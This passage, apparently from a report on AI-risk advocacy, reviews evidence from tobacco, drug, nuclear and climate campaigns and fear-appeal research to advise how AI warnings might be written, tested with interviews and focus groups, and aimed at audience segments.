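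Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign may have failed because the company had little interest in its success. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* reports that tobacco companies counted news coverage and tracked their own public image, but never checked whether fewer young people smoked. Their advertisements avoided the health consequences of smoking and presented it as something for adults, which may appeal to a 14-year-old who wants to seem older. The Chinese teenagers in the study rated the Philip Morris advertisement among the least effective they saw.

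The Real Cost, the Food and Drug Administration's first national campaign of this kind, focused on the consequences of tobacco use. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people from November 2013 to March 2016. Among those who had never smoked at the outset, greater exposure to the campaign was associated with lower odds of starting. *Impact of The Real Cost Campaign on Adolescents’ Recall*, a telephone survey of 1,125 adolescents, found that 88 percent remembered at least one of four advertisements. Those who did were more likely to expect serious harm from smoking, but the estimate is very imprecise because so few remembered none. Their odds of expecting serious harm could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 26 times those of adolescents who remembered none.

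The FDA later extended the campaign to e-cigarettes. This is a closer parallel to AI because the long-term harm of e-cigarettes was still uncertain when the advertisements ran. MacMonegle, Smith and colleagues surveyed young people in 2018 and again in 2019 for *Effects of a National Campaign on Youth Beliefs and Perceptions* (2022). Respondents who reported seeing more advertisements were more likely to agree with the campaign's claims. This supports the idea that a campaign can teach people about a less settled risk, but the study measured beliefs rather than vaping, so it does not show that people act on what they learn.

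### A costly campaign that failed

Congress gave the White House drug policy office nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. A large advertising agency managed it, and other agencies donated most of the advertisements. According to Westat, the research company that evaluated it, the campaign combined television, radio and other advertising with public relations, and addressed parents as well as young people.

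*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports an evaluation of the campaign. Between September 1999 and June 2004, interviewers visited nationally representative groups of young people at home up to four times to ask about their exposure to the campaign, marijuana use and attitudes to marijuana. The first round included 8,117 young people and the last 5,126. Most analyses found no effect. In one round, however, those who had seen more advertisements were later less intent on avoiding marijuana and thought others disapproved of it less. Those with more exposure in the third round were also more likely to have tried marijuana by the fourth.

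The evidence that the campaign failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The harmful associations were small (between 0.05 and 0.11 in size, where 1 is a perfect association), and the margin of error around the result for trying marijuana extended to zero. When researchers run many analyses, a few are likely to suggest harm by chance, but the unfavourable results appeared in more than one group. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a summary by Congress's audit office of Westat's analysis. Westat found that, over the whole campaign, exposure was associated with higher rates of first marijuana use among girls and among those aged about 13. It found no effect on whether existing users quit.

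Advertisements that kept warning teenagers about marijuana may have persuaded them that many others were using it. The campaign's evaluators suggested in a 2006 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, that this belief might explain the later unfavourable effects of exposure to the advertisements. After these findings, the campaign lost funding and its managers redesigned it. Carpenter and Pechmann (2011) studied the new version, Above the Influence, separately in *Exposure to the Above the Influence Antidrug Advertisements and Adolescent Marijuana Use*.

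An AI campaign could make the same mistake by complaining in an advertisement that almost nobody calls Congress about AI, or that everyone has handed their work to chatbots, which implies that doing nothing is normal. Before it spends money, a group can check for this by asking people who have seen the draft what they think others do. It should also ask people who haven't seen the draft about their beliefs and intentions, because audience size and recall scores would not have revealed the problem with the anti-drug campaign.

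### Results for other health subjects

Tobacco is an unusually favourable subject for campaigns. *Proactive prevention* summarises reviews that found moderate to strong evidence of benefit from some campaigns on tobacco, physical activity and nutrition, but none for others on alcohol, certain cancer screenings, mental health and obesity. Results also differed between campaigns on the same subject. *“Study Natural” without Drugs* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of health campaigns from 1966 to 2012, which found that such campaigns can increase knowledge and change behaviour.

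When campaigns change behaviour, the change is usually small. *A Community-wide Media Campaign to Promote Walking in a Missouri Town* reports that people who had noticed a local campaign differed from those who had not by 3 to 10 percentage points on various healthy behaviours, and describes this as typical of health campaigns. Some of that difference may arise because active people pay more attention to advertisements about walking. The 4-point effect of tripling the Tips dose is a safer figure for planning because it comes from random assignment.

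Heavy advertising can also fail in a rigorous test. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* describes a 20-month radio campaign on maternal and child health in Burkina Faso that led to little significant change in behaviour, perhaps because the beliefs it tried to change were deeply rooted. A review of child survival campaigns found evidence of behaviour change in 26 of 32 studies, but weak studies and a tendency to publish successes could have inflated that proportion. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* cites a review of ten tobacco campaigns in five countries that judged all of them cost-effective, and the same caution applies to that result.

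### Which methods might work for AI

Tobacco campaigners could say without qualification that smoking kills, because doctors had already counted the deaths and experts agreed on the cause. An AI campaign mostly describes harm that has not happened, and has to tell people that experts disagree about it. Each method that worked against smoking therefore needs to be assessed separately for use in AI campaigns.

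**Sustained advertising.** Results tend to fade when the advertising stops. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* found that quit attempts and intentions to quit rose for several years, then levelled off in 2008 and 2009, when the state cut back its advertising. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, studied Florida after its own "truth" campaign, a forerunner of the national one, ended. Youth smoking was still falling in 2004 but had risen among those aged 16 and over by 2006. Neither study had a comparison state, so other causes are possible, but both results fit the evidence on dose from Tips.

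Anti-smoking campaigns need to advertise permanently, partly because quitters relapse and more teenagers reach the age when people start smoking every year. An AI campaign group that wants to influence one vote may do better to spend its whole budget in the weeks before it, while a group that wants lasting public understanding is closer to the position of the health agencies. Neither can assume that 800 points is the right amount of advertising, because that figure comes from quit attempts among smokers. AI is also constantly in the news, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in may reach more people in a week than the group's advertisements do in a quarter.

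Tips cost an average of $70 million a year, more than most advocacy groups can raise. A smaller budget could buy a sparse national campaign or a full-strength one in a few television markets. If the Tips curve applied to AI campaigns, the national campaign might influence more people in total, because the first rating points have the most effect. But the effect in any one place would be too small to detect. A group that wants to learn whether its message works should concentrate its ads in a few markets and compare them with similar markets where the ads didn't run.

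**Real people's testimony.** Tobacco campaigns can show a former smoker with lung disease, who is herself an example of the harm. Nobody has died from superintelligence, so campaigns about it have no equivalent witness. People who have lost money to AI scams or jobs to automation can describe those harms, but their stories are about today's systems and don't show that future ones could end humanity. Researchers who resign and explain their fears, such as Jacob Coxon, are closer to the subject, but they can only report what they know and believe. Viewers have to decide whether to trust their judgement, and another researcher may tell them the opposite.

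The tobacco evidence also doesn't show how much testimony itself contributed. The 2013 trial randomised the amount of advertising and used similar material everywhere, so we can conclude that more Tips was better than less, but not how Tips would have done with actors or statistics. Davis, Patel and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2010 review in *The Lancet*, in support of advertisements about the damage smoking does over those about secondhand smoke or how to quit. That comparison is between subjects, and testimony was only one way of presenting them. An AI group that uses insiders should test them against another messenger who makes the same argument.

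**The Tips campaign gave smokers a specific action to take and a service to help them quit.** About two thirds of its 2012 advertisements gave the number of a quitline, a free telephone service that helps people stop smoking. *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines* (Davis, Alexander and colleagues, 2015) found that an additional 100 advertising rating points in a week was associated with 89 more calls in a typical telephone area code. US Tobacco Atlas' *Tips From Former Smokers® (Tips®)* puts the total at 2.1 million additional calls between 2012 and 2023. Smokers who use a quitline have 60 percent better odds of stopping than those who try alone.

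*Cessation Outcomes Among Quitline Callers in Three States* cites figures from 23 state quitlines, where calls rose by 89 percent during the 2012 campaign but the number of callers who went seven days without smoking rose by only 22 percent. The advertisements may have attracted people who were less ready to quit than earlier callers, or the quitlines may have struggled to help so many people at once.

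AI campaigns have no equivalent of a quitline, because no service can reduce an individual caller's risk from AI. The closest substitute is a phone number or web page that finds a person's legislators, explains the relevant bill and connects the call. This makes calling easier, but success depends on a legislator who may ignore the call. It may also attract less committed people, as the quitline advertisements perhaps did, and congressional staff could notice that many callers are reading from a script they don't understand. The method used to measure quitline campaigns also works well here. A group that runs its own number can count calls by area code each week and see whether they rise where it advertises.

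**Accompanying policy.** Australian researchers compared monthly smoking rates with advertising and prices from 1995 to 2006. They found that 390 rating points of anti-smoking advertising a month reduced the smoking rate by 0.3 percentage points. A price rise that would have amounted to 30 cents a packet for someone earning $1,000 a week had the same effect. Smokers who see the advertisements also pay the higher price, so the two measures can reinforce each other. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of reviews, concludes that media campaigns should be part of larger programmes if they are to change behaviour.

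AI campaigns are still trying to get their laws passed, so they are better compared with health campaigns that tried to build support for new policies. Those campaigns have a less encouraging record. Many obesity campaigns failed to win public support for broader policies against obesity, according to *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology*. Most had focused on awareness and personal attitudes rather than on the conditions that make people overweight. Evaluations of media campaigns aimed at health policy are also scarce. *Using media to impact health policy-making* found only ten that met its criteria. One of them assessed a Pakistani television programme that asked district health officials to make commitments on camera, and it relied on interviews with 20 of the 31 participants.

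**Exposing the industry.** The method of "truth" may suit AI better than that of Tips, because it focuses on what companies have done rather than on a disease that viewers can picture. AI companies have published reports on their own systems' break-ins, and the lawsuit and the subpoena over the Hugging Face incident may bring out more documents. A campaign could quote these without exaggerating.

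The parallel with tobacco has limits. Tobacco companies denied a scientifically established danger, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk openly about the dangers of AI, so an advertisement accusing them of hiding those dangers would be inaccurate. Campaigners could fairly ask why they keep building systems they describe as dangerous. Teenagers who came to distrust tobacco companies could act on that distrust by not smoking. Someone who comes to distrust an AI company has learned about its conduct, but may still not know how its systems could cause a catastrophe or which law would prevent one.

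## Fear appeals and dangers that individuals cannot avert alone

Many of the Tips advertisements followed a frightening story with a quitline number, but AI campaigns have no real equivalent of a quitline. A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such messages work. Much of the argument is about efficacy, the belief that a recommended response works and that one is able to carry it out. It is much easier to give people this belief about a vaccine than about a danger that only governments and companies can reduce.

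### How people respond to a threat

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, a leading account of why some fear appeals succeed and others fail. According to the model, people who encounter a frightening message make two judgements, one after the other.

People who receive a fear appeal first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy). The writer of a leaflet about tetanus can answer both questions in two sentences, by explaining that the vaccine prevents the disease and that the local clinic gives it without an appointment.

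People who are satisfied on both points try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who are afraid but see no workable response try to control their fear instead, which makes them feel better but leaves the danger unchanged. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* explains that others distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny that it exists.

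Suppose a bus driver sees an advertisement that says only that AI could kill everyone. She may decide that it sounds like a film, or that scientists will solve the problem. She may also believe the advertisement, conclude that everyone is doomed and think about something else. A pollster would then count her among those who accept the danger, although she doesn't intend to do anything about it.

An advertisement that asked her to call her senator would easily raise her self-efficacy, since almost anyone can make a phone call. Raising her response efficacy would be harder, because she would have to believe that a law could reduce the danger, that enough other people would call to get it passed, and that her own call would help.

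Under this model, a more frightening advertisement about AI risks should increase denial but not action among people who doubt that anything can be done.

### What the experiments show

The largest test of such predictions is *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015). It covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Every study randomly assigned some people to a frightening message and others to a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined each study's measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score.

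Fear appeals shifted what people thought or did in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35. With an effect of this size, about 61 percent of the people who saw the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's median. The messages had a much larger effect on fear itself, raising it by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt.

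Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that efficacy statements help but that fear appeals work without them. They found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Some individual studies had strongly negative results, but most of those were small.

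Three other results bear on how to write a warning about AI:

- Extremely frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. This comparison used only 21 samples, so the true difference could be fairly large in either direction.
- Messages that asked people to do something once had twice the effect of those that asked for a repeated behaviour (0.43 against 0.21). That favours asking for one phone call over asking for years of activism.
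- Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed people's own risk did. Warnings about extinction dwell on severity, and often leave viewers to work out whether it could happen in their lifetime.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok read the evidence very differently. Their *Threatening communication* (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. Just six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only where efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and stronger efficacy changed it only where the threat was high (by 0.71). They advise campaigners to use threats only when a pilot study has shown that the message raises efficacy.

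A larger group that included all three researchers went further in Kok, Peters and colleagues' *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), arguing that existing evidence does not support any positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín's *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, so this was partly an argument between two established camps. Both agree that a threat works better when people believe they can do something about it, but they disagree about what happens when people don't believe this.

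The two meta-analyses can both be right because they answer different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues can show that frightening messages persuade people on average because the experiments assigned those messages at random. Their comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements is weaker because it is between studies that may also have differed in many other ways. Peters and colleagues compared high and low efficacy within the same experiments and looked only at behaviour, which gives a fairer test of Witte's model. But they had only six studies, so they may have missed a small effect, and their finding of no effect is not evidence that threats backfire.

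People can also believe that they are able to avert a danger even when a message doesn't tell them so. Most people already know that they can floss their teeth and that flossing is good for them, so a frightening leaflet about gum disease may work without saying it. Few people believe they can help prevent an AI catastrophe, so the effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement is a doubtful guide to AI warnings that also lack one.

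In one of the larger experiments in the 2015 collection, Wong and Cappella (2009) tested anti-smoking messages on 555 people. Stronger threats raised intentions by 0.81 standard deviations when the message also made a strong case for efficacy, and had no effect when it did not. In other experiments, the efficacy message made little difference to the effect of the threat. In one on tetanus vaccination, the threat worked about equally well with and without it.

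Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they explained that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of taking it made no difference. Much of the evidence came from the same studies as the 2015 analysis, so this is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation. If this finding holds for AI, campaigns should say less about how easy it is to call a senator and more about why the call, and the law, might achieve something.

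A message can tell people that they are capable without convincing them. Bigsby and Albarracín also summarise a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of studies that tried to change how people judged risks. The effect was 0.98 in studies that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy, compared with 0.38 in those that raised only response efficacy. Each figure rests on fewer than ten studies, but the difference suggests that self-efficacy may matter when a message actually changes it.

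This evidence comes mainly from students and from research on health. University students made up well over half of the samples, most researchers measured the outcome on the same day, and only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Researchers also measure behaviour least often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes, intentions and willingness to talk about vaccines. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

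### Does talk of extinction drive people away?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that an efficacy statement would not fix warnings about extinction, because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They think a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch the public's attention, but that most people will then dismiss it. They also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

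They base this on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety. People first push the thought away or tell themselves that they are not at risk. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend themselves indirectly by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem.

Most of the classic experiments concern this indirect defence and have little to do with whether people listen to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite, for example, a 1989 paper by Rosenblatt and colleagues. In its best-known experiment, municipal judges who had just answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, compared with $50 among other judges. The researchers took this as a sign that thoughts of death made the judges harsher towards someone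 who had broken a moral rule. The result does not show that the judges avoided thinking about a threat or rejected advice on how to reduce it.

The evidence for the theory is also mixed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a moderate effect of death reminders, though unpublished failures may have inflated that average. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated a well-known study in which Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The replication found no such effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had helped to design it. Supporters of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappeared when they left those laboratories out. Other researchers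 dispute that reanalysis. The failure concerns only one experiment, but the theory is still a weak basis for a rule about what the public can bear to hear.

More direct evidence comes from fear appeals that mention death, which 89 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis involved. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from terror management theory, and the data supported none of them. On the day people saw them, messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect than other fear appeals (0.16 against 0.34). The margins of error overlapped slightly, so the difference may be chance, but it would fit a mild defensive reaction. People did not simply dismiss the messages that mentioned death, since their effect was still positive that day and was 0.35 after more than two weeks.

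Most of those messages warned people about their own death from causes such as smoking or dangerous driving. People could react differently to a warning that everyone might die, and the meta-analysis does not rule that out. However, the polls on extinction make it unlikely that people generally refuse to think about the subject.

Extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. People may have rated it poorly because it reminded them of death, because they found it far-fetched, or because they saw nothing they could do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. If the reminder of death is the obstacle, campaigners have to talk about something else, but if extinction seems far-fetched or hopeless, they could explain how the danger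 might arise and what would reduce it.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford tested this more directly by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lost control of it. The fourth was a control group. One version of the article described only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The dissertation's policy questions came from a 2023 poll, so it dates from that year or soon after, when its participants had heard far less about AI risk than Americans have by now.

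The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9 percent gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. This is evidence against the idea that people reflexively dismiss talk of catastrophe.

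All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers of either the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more inclined than the control group to look for more information and to talk to others about the risks.

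Readers were randomly assigned to articles, so these results are experimental, but the explanations for them are correlational. People who felt more fear and found the article more credible saw more risk, and the frightening article lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible. People's support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether they thought it would be effective than on their fear. But the experiment did not randomly assign fear or the belief that regulation would be effective. Readers who already favored regulation may have called it effective for that reason, and readers who already worried about AI may have found the article more frightening.

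The study also used only one article of each kind. The hopeful version gave readers different facts as well as a different mood, so the facts could explain any difference in their responses. The author warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the link between support and perceived effectiveness is what one would expect from Witte's model, and it deserves a proper test. Researchers could give everyone the same description of the danger, then tell a randomly chosen half how a particular regulation would reduce it.

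### Two earlier collective dangers

Nuclear war resembles an AI catastrophe in that no private precaution does much good. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in a nearby town slowly die of radiation. About 100 million people watched. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak.

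*Before and After The Day After* (Adams and colleagues, 1986), however, surveyed Americans immediately before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions about nuclear war and arms policy. This may be because most viewers already knew nuclear war would be horrific, and because the film recommended no policy. Straight afterwards, ABC broadcast a discussion in which the Secretary of State, George Shultz, defended the government's approach, so a frightened viewer could conclude that the government was already dealing with the danger. Surveys taken so soon after a film cannot detect slower effects, such as a conversation that leads someone to join a campaign months later.

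The film did affect President Ronald Reagan, a viewer with unusual power to reduce the danger. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. He had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, so nobody can say how much the film contributed. But a frightening message may achieve more with a few people who can act than with millions who cannot, which is one argument for showing AI warnings to legislators.

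Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the film's success to people's experience. Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were within living memory, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. That difference is real, but the film may not have caused a large change in opinion that needs explaining.

The evidence on climate change is better because researchers have run much larger experiments on it. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants had to pick out certain numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page they completed.

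Different interventions worked best for different outcomes. Thinking about how climate change affected them and the place where they lived raised people's belief most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 percent. A gloomy account of the consequences increased sharing most, by 12.1 percent. No intervention made people plant more trees, and several made them plant fewer. One of the eleven described collective successes, such as the repair of the ozone layer, so evidence that joint action works was also not enough to make people plant more trees.

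An AI group that judged its advertisements by how often people shared them would have picked the gloomy message, and might have considered it a success even if the audience did nothing more. The effects were also largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

The tree-planting result is a limited guide to political action. Picking out numbers is dull, and people who have just spent several minutes reading or writing may be less willing to do it. Calling a senator takes a different kind of effort, and people may do it out of anger or duty. Still, the experiment makes it risky to assume that a message that increases belief or sharing will also lead people to call.

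### Rewriting a warning

A familiar kind of short warning is "Superintelligent AI could kill us all, and nobody is stopping it." The first half presents the most severe threat possible without explaining how it could arise or how uncertain it is. The second half implies that nobody is resisting or that resistance has failed. It also makes inaction look normal, as the federal anti-drug campaign may have made marijuana use look normal.

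Suppose the group behind it supports a bill in one US state that would require independent safety tests. If the details of the bill and the vote were true, it could write this instead:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Some leading researchers fear that we could lose control of such systems within our lifetimes, and that everyone could die. Others think this very unlikely, and nobody can calculate the odds. A bill in our state senate would let independent inspectors test the most powerful systems and block any that fail. The bill would not remove the danger, because companies could still build these systems elsewhere, but other states could copy the law. The bill is two votes short, and Senator Reyes is undecided. Call her office this week, say that you live in her district, and ask her to vote yes.

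The new version states the threat's cause and makes the threat personal with the words "within our lifetimes". It then describes a collective response and what that response could and could not achieve. The vote count gives the reader a reason to think that one call might matter. The message also asks for a single action, which fear appeals seem to encourage more easily than a lasting habit.

The new version is about ten times as long as the original, so it would suit a leaflet or a one-minute video better than a billboard. Admitting that the bill would not remove the danger may also reduce response efficacy somewhat. The group should accept that reduction, because people who call believing that the bill will save them would be acting on a false promise.

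When the group tests the draft, it should measure perceived efficacy as well as worry by asking readers whether they think the bill would reduce the danger and whether calls could change the vote. If the leaflet makes readers more worried but no more hopeful that the bill or the calls would work, the group should rewrite the part about the response and leave the description of the threat unchanged.

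## Interviews, focus groups and dial tests

The rewritten warning about the state bill relies on guesses about its readers, for example that they have some idea how a company could lose control of its own software. A campaign can check such guesses by talking to people before it writes anything (formative research) and again once it has a draft (a pretest). Both usually involve a few dozen people at most, so they can show what people think and why, but not how common those views are.

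### Mapping what people already believe

*Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, sets out a method for the first stage. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. It can be wrong in ways that a survey would miss because its writers wouldn't think to ask about them.

One of their main examples is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Radon decays within weeks once no more of it gets in, but some people said in interviews that it would contaminate a house permanently, as they supposed all radioactive material did. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet that only described the danger would leave the belief in place. Experts might never mention the decay because it seems obvious to them.

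The researchers first ask experts what causes the risk and what reduces it, and draw the answers as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They then interview members of the public individually. The interviewer opens with something like "Tell me about radon" and at first follows up only on what the person brings up, since a more specific question would give away what experts consider important. The researchers compare each transcript with the diagram and list what people left out, what they got wrong and what they worried about that isn't in the diagram. They then give a questionnaire to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is. After these steps, they write the message, concentrating on the gaps that would change someone's decision if filled, and test it on new readers.

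If one person in ten holds a belief and always mentions it, 30 interviews have a 96 percent chance of revealing it at least once. A small number of interviews can therefore find most of the common misconceptions.

Drawing the expert diagram is the hard part for AI. Experts on radon largely agreed about the arrows, but a diagram of how advanced AI might endanger humanity would have to mark the disputed ones, such as whether present methods can produce systems more capable than people, or whether such systems would resist being switched off. If a campaign group consulted only its own staff and allies, it would count the public's disagreement with the group as ignorance.

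The interviews could still be very useful. A retired teacher might say that AI cannot be dangerous because programmers write every rule it follows. This is wrong, and believing it makes losing control of an AI system seem impossible, so the message should correct it. She may also not know what kind of chip these systems run on, but learning that wouldn't change her view of the danger.

### Dividing the audience into segments

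Interviews may show that people worry about AI for different reasons, in which case one message may not suit them all. Segmentation divides an audience into groups whose members are alike in ways that matter to the campaign. Age and sex are the easiest characteristics to use, but people of the same age and sex can hold very different views, so researchers often group people by their attitudes.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31 percent were confident AI would benefit humanity. Slightly more people were concerned about its effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent), and 69 percent of parents worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. But people considered AI a less important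 problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

The survey also included fifteen questions designed to divide people. For each, respondents moved a slider to show where they stood between two opposite statements. With only two sliders, we could plot each respondent as a dot on a sheet of paper and look for clusters. Fifteen sliders would need fifteen dimensions, so we need a computer to find the clusters.

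The analysts first put all the sliders on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to combine questions whose answers tended to go together. If people who expect AI to damage the economy also expect it to damage their own prospects, one score can capture most of the information in both answers. Without this step, five questions about the economy would influence the grouping far more than one question about children. The first three combined scores captured 49 percent of the variation in the answers.

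Next, the analysts assumed that the dots came from several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape (a Gaussian mixture model). The computer first guesses where the clouds are and calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each one. It then moves and reshapes the clouds to fit those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. Finally, it assigns each respondent to the cloud they most probably belong to. Someone with a 45 percent chance of belonging to one cloud and a 40 percent chance of belonging to another is assigned to the first, and the label doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

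Adding clouds always improves the fit, so the analysts needed a rule for when to stop. They used the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower scores are better:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L measures how well the model fits the answers, n is the number of respondents and k is the number of quantities the model estimates, such as the position of each centre. With 10,000 respondents, ln n is about 9.2, so each additional quantity has to raise ln L by at least 4.6 to be worth including. Twenty clouds was the best choice by this rule. But answers to slider questions often pile up at the ends and in the middle, and the model may need several clouds to describe one oddly shaped group, so the twenty clouds don't necessarily represent twenty kinds of people.

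Seismic chose five of the twenty segments because their members were more likely to take civic action and were either more concerned about AI or thought their jobs more exposed to it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe two of them in detail. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active and keen users of AI, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry more about future generations, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI. An advertisement about office workers losing their jobs might interest the first segment but not the second.

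The two segments are estimated at 20.2 million and 31.2 million people, or roughly 4 and 7 percent of adults in the five countries. If the Tech-Positive Urbanites were spread evenly, fewer than 100 of them would be among the American respondents. The analysis gave each country equal weight, so Poles influenced the clusters as much as Americans did. A group campaigning in one US state should therefore treat the two profiles as ideas to check against its own interviews.

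Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise, so they suit a campaign that wants people to call their legislators. A campaign that wants informed concern might do better with one of the fifteen segments that Seismic set aside.

### Running a focus group

A focus group is a guided discussion among perhaps six to ten people, usually strangers. Recruiters find participants with a short questionnaire that hides the exact subject, so that people with strong views on AI don't volunteer disproportionately. The questionnaire should screen out anyone who works in AI, politics or advertising. If the campaign has chosen a segment, the questionnaire can include the few slider questions that best distinguish that segment's members.

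People talk more freely among others like themselves, so researchers often hold separate groups, such as one kind for conservatives and another for liberals. They need at least two groups of each kind because one talkative participant can skew a session.

The moderator should not be the person who wrote the draft. She starts with broad questions about technology and daily life, lets participants bring up AI themselves, and shows the draft only after hearing what they already think. Participants write down their first reaction privately before anyone speaks. When someone calls an advertisement "scary", she asks which part and what it made them think would happen. She doesn't correct mistakes until the end, because she is there to find them.

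Focus groups can reveal the reasons behind survey results. In Seismic's groups, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. An advertisement saying that AI threatens jobs might therefore prompt viewers to retrain. If the campaign wants them to call a legislator, it has to explain what a law could do that retraining could not.

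The polling firm Slingshot Strategies tried to combine the detail of a focus group with the size of a poll in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). It asked 1,087 American adults open questions about AI and recorded their spoken answers. The respondents could not influence each other, and the sample was large enough to count how many people held each opinion. But there was no moderator to ask respondents what they meant.

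### How a dial test works

In a dial test, each participant holds a dial that typically runs from 0 to 100 and starts with it set to 50. The moderator explains what the numbers mean, for example that a higher number means "more convincing", and plays a recording of the message. A computer reads all the dials every second and draws the average as a moving line, often with separate lines for men and women or for each political party. The moderator can then replay the moment the line fell and ask people why they turned their dials down.

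It is easy to read too much into the average line from a dial test. An average of 50 could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the room is at 20 and the other half at 80. In a group of eight, one person who turns the dial from 50 to 10 lowers the average by five points. People take a second or two to react, so a fall may be a response to the previous sentence. They also turn the dial up for things they already believed, so a statement about protecting children will probably score well without changing anyone's mind.

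Dials also don't measure understanding, since people can turn up the dial for a sentence they have misread.

### Think-aloud interviews and retelling

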